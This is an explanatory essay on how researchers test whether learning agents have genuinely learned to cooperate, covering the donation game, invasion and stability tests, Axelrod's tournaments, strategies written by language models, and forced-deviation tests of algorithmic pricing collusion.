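# Testing whether learning agents have learned to cooperate

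## What would count as genuine cooperation among agents that learn?

In game theory, cooperation means giving up some of one's own payoff so that someone else gains. Biologists, economists and computer scientists have long studied how it can arise among self-interested individuals. Much of the recent work concerns learning agents, which are people, animals or computer programs that change their behaviour in response to experience. Such agents sometimes end up cooperating all the time. It is then hard to tell whether they have learned an arrangement that withstands cheating or a habit that would break down the first time an agent cheated, because the two look the same until someone cheats.

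### The donation game

*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe, 2024) uses the donation game for its worked results. In this game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A player who cooperates loses c and gives the partner a larger benefit b. Defecting changes neither player's payoff. Suppose b = 3 and c = 1. Two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn 0. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gains 3. Defecting is therefore better by 1 whatever the partner does, so self-interested players who meet once will both defect, although each would be better off if both cooperated. Games with this structure are called prisoner's dilemmas.

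Repetition changes the calculation because a player can respond to the partner's earlier moves. The simplest way to do so is a reactive strategy, which depends only on the partner's last move. The player cooperates with probability p if the partner cooperated and with probability q if the partner defected. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, call r = p − q the degree of reciprocity, since it measures how much a player's behavior depends on the partner's. Each of the four best-known strategies corresponds to a choice of p and q. The payoffs below are long-run averages per round with b = 3 and c = 1.

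| Strategy | (p, q) | r | Cooperation among its own kind | Payoff to a partner who always cooperates | Payoff to a partner who always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate (ALLC) | (1, 1) | 0 | every round | 2 | 3 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT), forgiving one defection in three | (1, 1/3) | 2/3 | every round | 2 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | (1, 0) | 1 | every round | 2 | 0 |
| Always defect (ALLD) | (0, 0) | 0 | never | −1 | 0 |

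*Evolutionary games on graphs* adds a third number to the pair (p, q) to specify the opening move. TFT opens by cooperating, while "suspicious" TFT has the same p and q but opens by defecting. Two suspicious TFT players who make no mistakes never cooperate. If players occasionally make mistakes, the opening move soon stops mattering.

### Why the cooperation rate proves little

In a group of ten ALLC players or a group of ten TFT players, everyone cooperates in every round and earns 2 each time, so an observer who recorded only the moves could not tell the groups apart. The difference appears when a player who always defects joins each group and plays 100 rounds with every member. Against each ALLC partner, the defector earns 3 a round, or 300 in all, compared with the 200 it would have earned by cooperating, and the partner ends with a loss of 100. Against each TFT partner, it earns 3 in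 the first round and nothing after that.

In some experiments the cooperation rate is misleading. Economists study a game similar to the donation game in which two sellers both do well if they keep prices high, but each would do even better by undercutting the other. High prices are then the cooperative outcome, at the customers' expense. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, discuss an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak in which learning algorithms held back output, which keeps prices up. The algorithms held back even more when they had no memory and cared only about the present. An agent with no memory cannot retaliate, and an agent with no interest in the future cannot fear retaliation, so mutual understanding did not keep those prices up. Calvano and colleagues suspect that the algorithms had failed to learn the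 most profitable strategy.

### Three ways for behaviour to change

Agents can come to cheat by at least three routes. One is selection, or its social counterpart, imitation: strategies that earn more leave more offspring or attract more copiers. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, describe imitation as "looking outward". In the simulations by Glynatsi and colleagues, members of a population compare payoffs in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more, while mutation introduces new strategies. Mutations are rare, so each mutant either takes over or dies out before the next appears, and the population usually consists of one resident strategy. No member has to work out which strategy is best. Imitation explains only part of how people choose, however. Zheng and colleagues cite behavioural experiments in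 which it accounted for about 62% of strategic choices.

An agent can also learn from its own payoff. The "selfish learner" of McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, compares its current strategy with a slightly altered version and switches if the altered one would earn more, whatever the effect on its partner. Wolfe and Plotkin's learners similarly adjust their strategy at each step in the direction that raises their payoff fastest (the payoff gradient). *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) points out that most research on what sustains cooperation has assumed selection or social learning. The results of that research may not apply to agents that learn by themselves.

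The third route is quicker and easier to miss. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models to play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma against a large variety of opponents. Sequence models are networks that read the whole history of a game and predict what comes next. The models were not told which opponent they faced, but a trained model inferred the opponent's strategy from its moves and settled on the best reply before the game ended. Its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) did not change.

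Experimenters commonly "freeze" an agent by switching off further training, and then treat it as fixed. It is fixed in the formal sense that the same history always produces the same probabilities for each move, as with tit-for-tat. But a frozen model with a long memory can still switch from cooperating to exploiting in the middle of a game, and a ten-round test could miss the switch.

Learning and selection can also act at the same time, at different speeds. McAvoy and colleagues let pairs of players learn over a short timescale while selection acted on the learning rules over a longer one.

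### Five claims

When researchers call a group of agents cooperative in some stronger sense than "they cooperated a lot", they usually have one of these in mind:

- Defection would not pay. No single co-player could earn more by departing from cooperation, given how the agents now behave.
- Rare exploiters cannot spread. A few defectors among many cooperators would earn less than the cooperators and die out.
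- Cooperation extends to strangers, partners with whom the agents never trained.
- Newcomers can take up the norm. An agent that arrives in ignorance of the group's rules can learn them there.
- Cooperation lasts under further learning. The agents go on adapting and still cooperate.

Glynatsi and colleagues make the claim about defection exact. They call a strategy "nice" if it is never the first to defect, and a "partner" if it is nice and leaves the co-player no profitable deviation. Suppose a nice reactive strategy cooperates with probability q after a defection. Against it, a permanent defector averages bq per round and a cooperator averages b − c, so defecting earns no more than cooperating when q is at most 1 − c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the limit is two thirds. TFT meets this condition, and so does GTFT if it forgives no more than two defections in three. ALLC has q = 1, so it is nice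 but not a partner.

The condition "no profitable deviation" must hold for every possible deviation. Tit-for-two-tats, for example, defects only after its opponent has defected twice in a row. A permanent defector gains from this only in the first two rounds. But a player who alternates between cooperating and defecting never triggers retaliation, and averages 2.5 a round, compared with 2 for always cooperating. Someone who tested the strategy only against a permanent defector would miss that it can be exploited.

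Even a true partner may not keep other strategies out of a population. A player that always cooperates (ALLC) earns exactly as much as the tit-for-tat (TFT) players around it, so selection doesn't remove it. ALLC players can then multiply by chance, through neutral drift, until there are enough of them for defectors to exploit. A population that resists a single defector today may therefore still be invaded over many generations.

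Testing agents with strangers raises a different difficulty, because ALLC passes by cooperating with anyone, while agents that have learned to cooperate with one particular partner may fail. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) trained pairs of pricing algorithms and measured their prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 the monopoly level. The pairs averaged 0.669, but this fell to 0.134 when the algorithms were frozen and re-matched with partners from other training runs.

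The claim about newcomers depends on what a norm is. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, define it as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by observable sanctions. This definition separates what an agent is able to do from what it is permitted to do. In their simulated cafés and shops, an agent can leave by the forbidden door, but it is then marked with a red cross that everyone can see and loses some reward. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, work with the same idea, and also count it as approval when an agent could have punished another but didn't.

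A norm can meet this definition without being cooperative. Li and colleagues deliberately chose arbitrary rules, such as the shape a queue must take, so that language models could not rely on customs they already knew. Vinitsky and colleagues observe that real norms can preserve inefficient economies or discriminate against classes of people. A newcomer that learns a group's norm has therefore learned to cooperate only if the norm was already cooperative.

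Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *After Cooperation Is Learned*, separate discovering cooperation from maintaining it under further learning. They continue training agents whose cooperation they have verified, and count cooperation as lost at the fifth failed check in a row. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the agents' incentives, but in one of the training arrangements they compared, it made learned cooperation more likely to collapse. The way a network is updated can therefore cause cooperation to break down even when the incentives to cooperate remain intact.

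### The dispute over the word

Economists have argued hardest over what counts as "genuine". Calvano and colleagues held in 2019 that high prices do not prove collusion, which requires a scheme of reward and punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) applies the label "spurious" to algorithms that keep prices high merely because they have overlooked a chance to earn more. The paper tested for the difference by removing either memory or nearly all weight on future profit, since a punishment scheme needs both. Algorithms that started with inflated estimates of what every price would earn, and tried alternatives only as results fell short of those estimates, still settled on high prices. Algorithms that explored at random priced competitively under those conditions, but reached more than 80% of monopoly profit once they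 could remember the last round and gave enough weight to future profit. This is good evidence that the first kind of algorithm was not genuinely colluding. It establishes less about the second kind, because high prices that require memory and patience are consistent with a punishment scheme but do not prove one.

*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) likewise requires both high long-run profits and a learned scheme of reward and punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that standard but deny that the algorithms meet it. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of their pairs, but the best possible deviation against the frozen partner raised profit by 17.5% on average. If collusion is genuine because cheating would be unprofitable, the test should use the most profitable way to cheat, so they have the stronger argument on this point.

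Evolutionary theorists count a cooperative strategy as genuine if it is stable, meaning that selection fails to dislodge it, whether or not anybody understood or intended the arrangement. Whether a strategy qualifies always depends on which mutants the modeller allows. Machine-learning researchers tend to require generalisation, so that an agent also cooperates with partners it didn't train with. To them, testing a pair of agents only with each other is like marking a student on the questions used in class, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso make essentially this complaint about the earlier pricing experiments.

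Norm theorists want agents to enforce norms as well as comply with them. Vinitsky and colleagues built agents that predict what the group would disapprove of and have a motive to punish it. A test can easily leave out enforcement. Li and colleagues open with a new care-home worker who must both follow and uphold the local rules, but their simulated newcomer can only move or wait. It cannot sanction anyone, so their benchmark measures only compliance.

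An obvious objection to all four criteria is that they reject a person who gives without expecting anything back, whom most people would call the most genuine cooperator, but accept a TFT player acting entirely out of self-interest. The unconditional giver plays ALLC. Other agents gain by defecting against ALLC, defectors spread through a population of it, and it never enforces anything. Its degree of reciprocity is even the same as ALLD's, since both ignore what the partner does.

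The objection is correct about the word. The tests measure whether an arrangement holds up, not whether its members mean well, so "genuine" is safe to use only when the specific test is named. Still, goodwill and robustness are compatible. McAvoy and colleagues also studied a learner that tries to raise the two players' joint payoff while their payoffs are close, and to narrow the gap when one gets ahead. This learner takes the other player's payoff into account and is still not easy to exploit.

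### Exploiter, stranger, norm learner

Testing most of the five claims requires an outsider, meaning an agent whose behaviour has just changed through selection or learning (a "newly adapted agent" for short). What the test reveals depends on what that agent adapted to.

An exploiter has adapted to take as much as it can from the group. In evolution it arises as a mutant, while an experimenter can produce one by freezing an agent and training another against it. Weis and colleagues did this, and their new agent learned to take an unfair share. An exploiter's success shows that the group was exploitable, but its failure is much weaker evidence that the group was not, because the exploiter may just have been a poor learner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso avoided this problem by calculating the best deviation exactly, which was feasible because their pricing game has only 225 possible situations.

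A stranger has also adapted, but to other partners. It does not aim to exploit the group, and it has not learned the group's habits. When cooperation with a stranger fails, it can be hard to tell which side is at fault, just as two competent drivers can collide if one learned to keep left and the other to keep right.

A norm learner keeps adapting to the group's idea of acceptable conduct after it arrives. In NormGym, the newcomer has 200 steps to act, watch others and see who gets sanctioned. Li and colleagues then test it in new situations with its beliefs about the norm held fixed. This mainly tests the newcomer, whereas an exploiter tests the group. But it still matters which components count as part of the agent. *Reading the Room* (2026) proposes a separate "normative module" that infers the norm and edits a newcomer's intended output to fit it. The newcomer might then comply perfectly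 even though the part of it that chooses what to do has learned nothing.

Testing whether cooperation lasts under further learning doesn't require an outside agent. Each time a member updates its strategy, it becomes a newly adapted agent whose partners had adapted to its previous strategy.

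## Can a cooperating population be invaded?

Evolutionary game theorists have a standard test for whether rare exploiters can spread through a group. They take a population in which everyone plays the same strategy (the residents), add one player with a different strategy (the mutant), and compare the mutant's payoff with the residents'. If players tend to copy strategies that earn more, the comparison shows whether the mutant strategy will spread or disappear. For simple strategies, this takes only arithmetic. But the theorist has to choose which mutants to test, and a population that resists all of them may still be invaded by one that wasn't tested.

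### The invasion test

In a very large population, a rare mutant almost never meets another mutant, so its score depends on how well it does against residents. A resident's score depends on how well residents do against each other. The mutant dies out if it scores lower than residents and spreads if it scores higher. If the scores are equal, the result depends on the occasional meetings between mutants.

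The definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy follows from this. Write π(A, B) for the payoff to A when it plays B. A strategy S is evolutionarily stable if, for every mutant M, one of two conditions holds:

- π(S, S) > π(M, S). The mutant does worse against residents than they do against each other.
- π(S, S) = π(M, S) and π(S, M) > π(M, M). The mutant does just as well against residents, but residents do better against the mutant than it does against itself.

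A strategy that rare mutants can equal but never beat is neutrally stable.

Luck also matters in a finite population. A mutant with an advantage can die out before anyone copies it, and one without an advantage can take over by chance. Suppose N players all earn the same and copy one another at random. Eventually everyone's strategy will trace back to one of the original N players, and each is equally likely to be that ancestor. A neutral mutant therefore takes over with probability 1/N, which theorists use as a benchmark. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) calls a resident "evolutionary robust" against a mutant whose chance of replacing it is no higher than 1/N.

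*Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* gives an example with 100 players. A single tit-for-tat (TFT) mutant among 99 players who always defect (ALLD) takes over with probability 0.013, compared with 0.010 for a neutral mutant. Selection therefore favours TFT, although about 987 in every 1,000 such mutants die out.

### A worked example

In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and a 0.9 chance of another round after each one, games last ten rounds on average, and two players who always cooperate (ALLC) earn 20 each. As before, a defector gains from a TFT partner only in the first round, but from an ALLC partner in every round.

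| Average total payoff to | against TFT | against ALLC | against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 20 | 20 | −1 |
| ALLC | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| ALLD | 3 | 30 | 0 |

TFT residents resist a defector, which earns 3 from each of them while they earn 20 from each other. ALLC residents don't, because a defector earns 30 from each of them. An ALLC mutant among TFT residents earns 20, the same as they do, and the second condition doesn't exclude it because both strategies also earn 20 against ALLC. TFT is therefore neutrally stable but not evolutionarily stable.

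ALLC can thus spread among the residents by neutral drift. Let x be its share of them. A rare defector earns 30x + 3(1 − x), or 3 + 27x, from an average resident. This exceeds 20 once x passes 17/27, about 63%. Defectors die out below that share and spread above it. Every resident cooperates in every round during this drift, so the cooperation rate stays at 100% right up to the invasion.

ALLD cannot invade a TFT population by itself, but it can once a neutral mutant such as ALLC has become common enough. García and van Veelen (2018) call this an indirect invasion in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Any one ALLC mutant is unlikely to spread that far. Because it is neutral, the expected number of its descendants stays at one. In a population of 100 where players switch strategy one at a time, the chance that those descendants ever number 63 is therefore 1 in 63. But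 new mutants keep arriving, and eventually one will spread far enough.

Longer games raise the threshold only slightly. With continuation probability δ, the threshold is 1 − c/(δb), which rises only to two thirds as games become very long. The same limit applied earlier to how often a single player could safely forgive, because over a long game a permanent defector does equally well in a group that is two-thirds ALLC and in a group whose members each forgive two defections in three.

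### Why no strategy is safe

TFT is not unusually fragile, since Selten and Hammerstein showed in 1984 that the repeated prisoner's dilemma has no evolutionarily stable strategy. García and van Veelen (2016) proved in *In and out of equilibrium I* that if the game is likely enough to continue, every equilibrium has a neutral mutant that can drift in and give a second mutant an advantage.

TFT deters defectors by retaliating, but cooperators never provoke one another, so a mutant that has lost the ability to retaliate earns as much as the residents. More generally, a strategy specifies a move after every possible history, while residents who make no mistakes produce only one history among themselves. A mutant can respond differently to all the other histories and still earn exactly what residents earn. Once there are enough of these mutants, a newcomer can profit from their different responses.

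A population of defectors can be invaded in the same way. Suspicious TFT, which opens by defecting, behaves exactly like ALLD in such a population, so it can spread by drift. García and van Veelen's second mutant cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner. With the payoffs used above, it loses 1.9 on average with an ALLD partner but earns 17 with a suspicious TFT partner, which responds to the opening cooperation by cooperating. The residents earn nothing from each other, so the mutant outperforms them once suspicious TFT makes up about a tenth of the population. Because cooperation and defection can each invade indirectly, these theorists expect populations to cycle between the two.

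Cleverer players face the same problem, because the proof allows any rule that turns a history into a move. García and van Veelen conclude that sophistication may matter less to these cycles than how new strategies arise.

Real players make mistakes, which provoke retaliation, so a mutant that never retaliates no longer earns exactly what residents earn. This difference doesn't protect TFT. When one of two TFT players defects by mistake, they can fall into a long exchange of reprisals, which ALLC players avoid. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* finds that ALLC easily invades TFT when errors occur, and that defectors then replace ALLC. A more serious limitation is that the proof establishes only that a route out of cooperation exists. Researchers need simulations to estimate how long a population will take to find it.

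### Cycles in simulations

Nowak and Sigmund simulated populations whose members played reactive strategies and imitated those who earned more. According to Wolfe and Plotkin's summary, most populations ended in unconditional defection. Occasionally, tit-for-tat (TFT) became established and was then replaced by generous tit-for-tat (GTFT), which resisted defectors. These players are far simpler than an agent like the Bayesian Reciprocator, which tries to infer its partners' motives.

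In the worked example, a lone TFT player does worse than the defectors, because it loses 1 to each of them while they earn nothing from each other. But TFT players earn 20 from one another, so they earn more than the defectors once they make up more than one in eighteen of the population, about 6%. They can pass that threshold by chance or because the population started out mixed.

Imhof and Nowak added mutation and found that populations no longer stayed at GTFT. They cycled between cooperative and uncooperative phases indefinitely. The two researchers also removed strategies one at a time to see what each contributed. TFT turned out to be a weak catalyst for cooperation, and ALLC a strong catalyst for defection, as the arithmetic above would suggest. (Agents that learn by following their own payoff gradient, without copying anyone, need not behave this way.)

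García and van Veelen examined how populations leave an equilibrium. They represented each strategy as a finite automaton, a machine that moves between internal states according to what its partner does, and set no limit on the number of states. A mutation could add or delete a state, change a state's move, or redirect a transition, so any finite automaton could eventually appear. They used the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and added 1 to every payoff. The continuation probability was 0.75, and one player in 10,000 mutated per generation.

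They also wrote an algorithm that computes the best possible reply to any resident strategy. In large populations, the residents were almost always at a Nash equilibrium, where no reply earns more than the residents' own strategy, but the populations still cycled. In García and van Veelen's earlier work, indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of the transitions in populations above 500, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000. A researcher who stopped such a simulation at a random moment and tested single mutants would usually have found none that could do better than the residents, even though cooperation was going to collapse later.

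### Axelrod's tournaments and the case for TFT

TFT is famous largely because it won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the 1980s. Entrants submitted programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every program played every other, and the highest average score won. The first tournament had 14 entries and the second had 63.

A tournament of this kind does not test for invasion, because the set of entrants stays the same however badly some of them do. A program can win by scoring well against opponents that selection would soon have removed. Its success also depends on which other programs happened to enter.

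Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran programs working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. TFT won about 63% of the runs. A little-known program by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so with different luck another program might have won Axelrod's original tournament. Borufsen's program plays much like TFT but has ways of escaping mutual defection, and every 25 turns it checks whether its opponent looks random or mostly hostile.

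The field suited TFT. Its programs cooperated 75% of the time on average, and Knight and colleagues point out that many entrants knew TFT had won the first tournament and wrote programs that would cooperate with it. With one to four newcomers added from a pool of 209 other strategies, TFT still won between 61% and 85% of the time. This is limited evidence of robustness, because at least 63 of the competitors, out of at most 67, came from the original field.

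TFT did lose its lead under larger changes. When each move had a 1% chance of being reversed by accident, it finished behind Borufsen's program, which came only 10th. In a field of 272 strategies without such errors, Borufsen's program came 16th, the highest of the original entries, and eleven of the fifteen strategies above it were products of machine training. *A new preprint*, the blog post announcing the work, concludes, "Generalising from that tournament is a mistake."

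After the re-run, the tournament is no longer a reason to think TFT is the best strategy in general. The re-run doesn't affect the invasion calculation, because a defector among TFT players still earns 3 from each of them while they earn 20 from each other. But that calculation shows only that TFT resists direct invasion by ALLD when nobody makes mistakes.

### Strategies written by language models

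In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) applied evolutionary competition to strategies written by two language models, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both since superseded. They asked each model for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in plain English, then had ChatGPT-4o turn the descriptions into Python programs. They used three prompts. The "default" prompt described the game, "refine" added a round of self-criticism, and "prose" described a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, without game-theory terms. Each combination of model, prompt and attitude yielded 25 programs.

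The competition had twelve players, each with one attitude. For every match of 1,000 rounds, a player drew one of the 25 programs for its attitude at random. After everyone had played everyone else, the simulation picked one player with a probability proportional to its total payoff and copied that player's attitude to another player picked at random. This process repeated until all twelve had the same attitude. Willis and colleagues ran each setting 100 times, both without noise and with it, where "noise" means a 10% chance that a move would be replaced by its opposite.

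If an attitude has no advantage, its chance of taking over the population should be about equal to its starting share, which is a third when four players start with it and two thirds when eight do. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with an entirely aggressive population.

| Model and prompt | 4 of 12 aggressive at the start | Same, with noise | 8 of 12 aggressive at the start | Same, with noise |
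|---|---|---|---|---|
| *No advantage* | *33* | *33* | *67* | *67* |
| ChatGPT-4o, default | 14 | 16 | 66 | 59 |
| ChatGPT-4o, refine | 19 | 28 | 49 | 63 |
| ChatGPT-4o, prose | 13 | 23 | 35 | 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 4 | 15 | 36 | 41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refine | 16 | 37 | 50 | 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prose | 14 | 17 | 41 | 61 |

Aggressive players were usually at a disadvantage. The only figure above the 33% benchmark was 37%, a difference small enough to be luck in 100 runs. Noise helped the aggressive players in eleven of the twelve comparisons. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides aggression, because a partner who breaks off a run of cooperation may have done so by accident, whereas without noise it must be deliberate.

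The payoffs explain the 66% for ChatGPT-4o's default prompt. Aggressive players earned 1.81 a round against each other, and cooperative players earned only 1.55 against them, so an aggressive population resists a rare cooperator. A cooperative population also resists a rare aggressor, since cooperators earned 3.00 from each other and the aggressor only 2.09 from them. The starting mix therefore decides which side selection favours. With eight aggressive players out of twelve, aggressive and cooperative players each earn an average total of about 21 a round against their eleven opponents. Neither side starts with an advantage, and the aggressive side wins about as often as its share of the players would predict.

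These runs were only a partial test of invasion. Every attitude started with at least two of the twelve players, and there was no mutation, so an attitude that died out could never return. Without noise, the cooperative and neutral programs behaved almost identically, so one could replace the other by drift. But once the aggressive players had died out, nobody was left to exploit any weakness that this drift created. A cooperative outcome therefore shows only that aggression died out once after starting with a sizeable share of the players.

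### Which mutants, and how often

An invasion test's result holds only for the mutants the modeller allowed and the rate at which they appeared. Even limiting the strategies to TFT, ALLC and ALLD favours cooperation, because two of the three cooperate with each other. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, compared this set with one containing every strategy that conditions on the opponent's last move. Cooperation was modestly but noticeably lower with the full set.

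The outcome also depends on which mutants can arise from which residents. Most models assume that every mutation is equally likely. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2012), García and Traulsen replaced this assumption with other reasonable ones and got less cooperation. Mutant strategies can also come from machine training. *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (2017) included such strategies among its invaders, and compared their success with that of a neutral mutant in populations of 3, 7 and 14.

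The mutation rate can reverse the result. Many simulations assume that mutations are extremely rare, because this makes them much faster to run. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak dropped this assumption in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023). In one of their models, 100 players chose among ALLD, ALLC and a GTFT that forgave one defection in ten, and the cost of cooperating was 70% of the benefit to the other player. When the mutation rate was below about 0.4%, almost all moves were defections. At rates between about 2.5% and 6%, most players used GTFT and about 90% of moves were cooperative. At much higher rates, defection became common again.

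Tkadlec and colleagues give two reasons for the improvement. Frequent mutation keeps supplying defecting populations with reciprocators, which helps the reciprocators reach the numbers they need. It also keeps a few defectors in cooperative populations, and these stop ALLC from spreading by drift. In the worked example, an ALLC player loses 10 in each meeting with a defector, while a TFT player loses only 1, so selection preserves the ability to retaliate as long as some defectors are present.

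A population that exploiters attack regularly can thus be harder to invade than one they have left alone for a long time. Tkadlec and colleagues also cite experiments in which people tried new strategies far more often than rare-mutation models assume. Those models predict near-total defection when cooperation requires a large sacrifice, and this prediction may therefore not apply to human groups.

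## What do a forced defection and a newly trained agent reveal?

In an evolutionary model, the theorist writes down the mutant's strategy and works out how it fares. When agents have learned their own strategies, the experimenter has to produce the mutant, either by briefly overriding one agent's choice or by training a new agent against the old ones. Economists have argued over what these interventions prove about pricing algorithms, which cooperate by keeping prices high. Both sides accept that simulated algorithms often do this, but they disagree about whether the threat of retaliation sustains the high prices.

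### How the algorithms learn

Most of the evidence comes from Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. A Q-learning agent keeps a table with one entry for every action in every situation, or state. The entry Q(s, a) is the agent's current estimate of what it will earn, now and later, if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. After each period it revises only the entry it has just used:

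new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit just earned + δ × highest Q in the next state)

The learning rate α sets how much weight new experience gets. The discount factor δ sets how much a unit of profit next period is worth compared with one now.

Calvano and colleagues published the best-known experiment in 2020. Two sellers with unit costs of 1 choose their prices at the same time from a list of 15. Each remembers only the two prices from the previous period, so each seller's table covers 225 states and has 3,375 entries. The discount factor is 0.95. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) gives the competitive price in this market as 1.47, at which each seller earns 0.223 a period. The monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, is about 1.93 and earns each of them 0.338.

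An agent has to experiment, because if it always took the action with the highest entry in its table, it would never discover errors in the other entries. These agents choose every price at random at first, then do so less and less often. In the version that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, an agent still chooses at random about 2% of the time after a million periods.

A single Q-learner in unchanging surroundings eventually finds the best policy if it tries every action in every state often enough. Two Q-learners that train together have no such guarantee, because each is part of the other's surroundings and keeps changing. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited to examine what each pair had learned until neither agent's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. This usually took between 400,000 and several million periods.

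### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues measured profit on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 the monopoly level. Across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration settings, average profit was between 0.70 and 0.90. These scores are high partly because most of the 15 available prices lie between the competitive and the monopoly price. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that two sellers choosing among these prices at random would earn 0.280 each, or about 0.50 on the same scale.

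Profits alone therefore could not show whether the agents had learned to cooperate, so Calvano and colleagues tested their strategies. They froze both agents, made one of them cut its price for a single period, and then let it return to its learned strategy. The reduced price was the one that would earn the most against the rival's current price. They repeated this with 1,000 separately trained pairs, and later tried every other possible cut.

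When both agents settled on the same price, it was most often 1.78. If one agent then cut its price by any amount, its rival lowered its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. The first agent then priced just above its rival, and both prices climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. Cutting the price cost the first agent 3–4% of its discounted profit on average. Across all the pairs, the cut lost money in more than 95% of cases.

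Some details of the response look more like punishment than like a disturbed system settling down. After a small cut, both agents lowered their prices below the level of the cut in the next period, which would not be expected of a system simply drifting back to its resting point. The deviating agent also lowered its own price as soon as it regained control, before its rival had reacted, as if it had learned to expect retaliation. None of the pairs punished permanently. Agents that did so would have fallen into permanent price wars while they were still experimenting, so training favoured strategies that could restart cooperation. In 92% of the pairs, prices returned to their long-run level from all 225 possible starting points.

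The experimenters also tested cases where retaliation could not matter. When they lowered δ to 0.35, so that the agents cared little about the future, the profit gain fell from over 0.80 to 0.16. Up to 0.12 of that 0.16 could arise just because the list of prices does not include the exact competitive price. Agents without memory also made only modest gains.

Calvano and colleagues calculated each agent's best response to its frozen rival. In about half the pairs, both agents were already playing their best response, at least in the states their play reached. The average shortfall from the best response was 0.2% of profit. They concluded that even a very clever opponent could gain little by exploiting agents that had finished training.

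### Punishment that deters nobody

Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, produced the same sequence of cut, loss and recovery with "blind" agents, which could not punish each other because each saw only its own last price. They still earned profits closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one. When Courthoud forced one agent to cut its price, the other could not see the cut and kept its own price high. The agent that had cut its price punished itself by cutting again, losing money for a couple of periods, and then returning to its original price.

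Courthoud's explanation is that agents rarely experiment twice in a row late in training. A blind agent tries a lower price for one period, then returns to its habitual response to a low price, which spoils the result. It never learns that keeping the lower price would have been more profitable. These agents technically meet a common definition of collusion, which requires only strategies that reward high prices and punish departures from them, even though neither agent deters the other from anything.

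Den Boer and colleagues raised a similar objection using a simplified market in which sellers can charge only the competitive price or the monopoly price. An agent that remembers the last period then has 16 possible strategies, so they could examine every pair. Undercutting raises a seller's profit from 0.338 to 0.368 for one period, while sellers who both charge the low price earn 0.223 each. Some strategies make undercutting unprofitable. For example, "win-stay, lose-shift" charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price last time and the low price otherwise. A seller that undercuts a partner using this strategy gains 0.030, loses about 0.115 in the next period, and then returns to the high price.

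They also constructed a pair that imitates this response. The first seller charges the low price only when it has just undercut the other, and the second only when the other has just undercut it. If an experimenter forces the first seller to undercut, both charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high price. The first seller loses money, as expected when cheating is punished. But the second seller could undercut in every period without retaliation, and would earn 9% more by doing so.

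The example proves that the price pattern does not establish deterrence, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the original results. If the experimenter had forced the second seller to undercut, no punishment would have followed and the cut would have been profitable. The choice of which agent makes the cut is arbitrary, so pairs like this one should fail the test about half the time. Since more than 95% of the cuts lost money, such pairs can hardly have made up more than a tenth of the total. Agents that punish themselves are a more serious worry, because they would pass the test no matter which of them made the cut.

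When den Boer and colleagues trained agents in the two-price market, 41% of the pairs ended with both playing win-stay, lose-shift. Another 2.4% ended with both ready to punish a single undercut forever, and 3.6% with both always charging the low price. The remaining 53% were not in equilibrium. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, so a good part of the high pricing did not come from an equilibrium with punishment. However, the test for equilibrium required a best response in all four possible states, including states the pair never reached, so two sellers could fail it even if neither could gain by departing from the high price.

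Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, proposes a general explanation for the high prices. Each agent forms its first estimates while its rival is also experimenting, so it learns what a price earns against a rival choosing at random. These estimates can be badly wrong once both agents have mostly stopped experimenting. In the market that Calvano and colleagues used, for instance, den Boer and colleagues put the best price against a random rival at 1.58, well above the competitive price of 1.47. Because both agents cut back on experimenting at the same time, few new trials correct the old errors, and an agent may never discover that it could gain by undercutting alone. Lambin argues that the same process also creates the apparent punishments, and that they therefore don't keep prices high.

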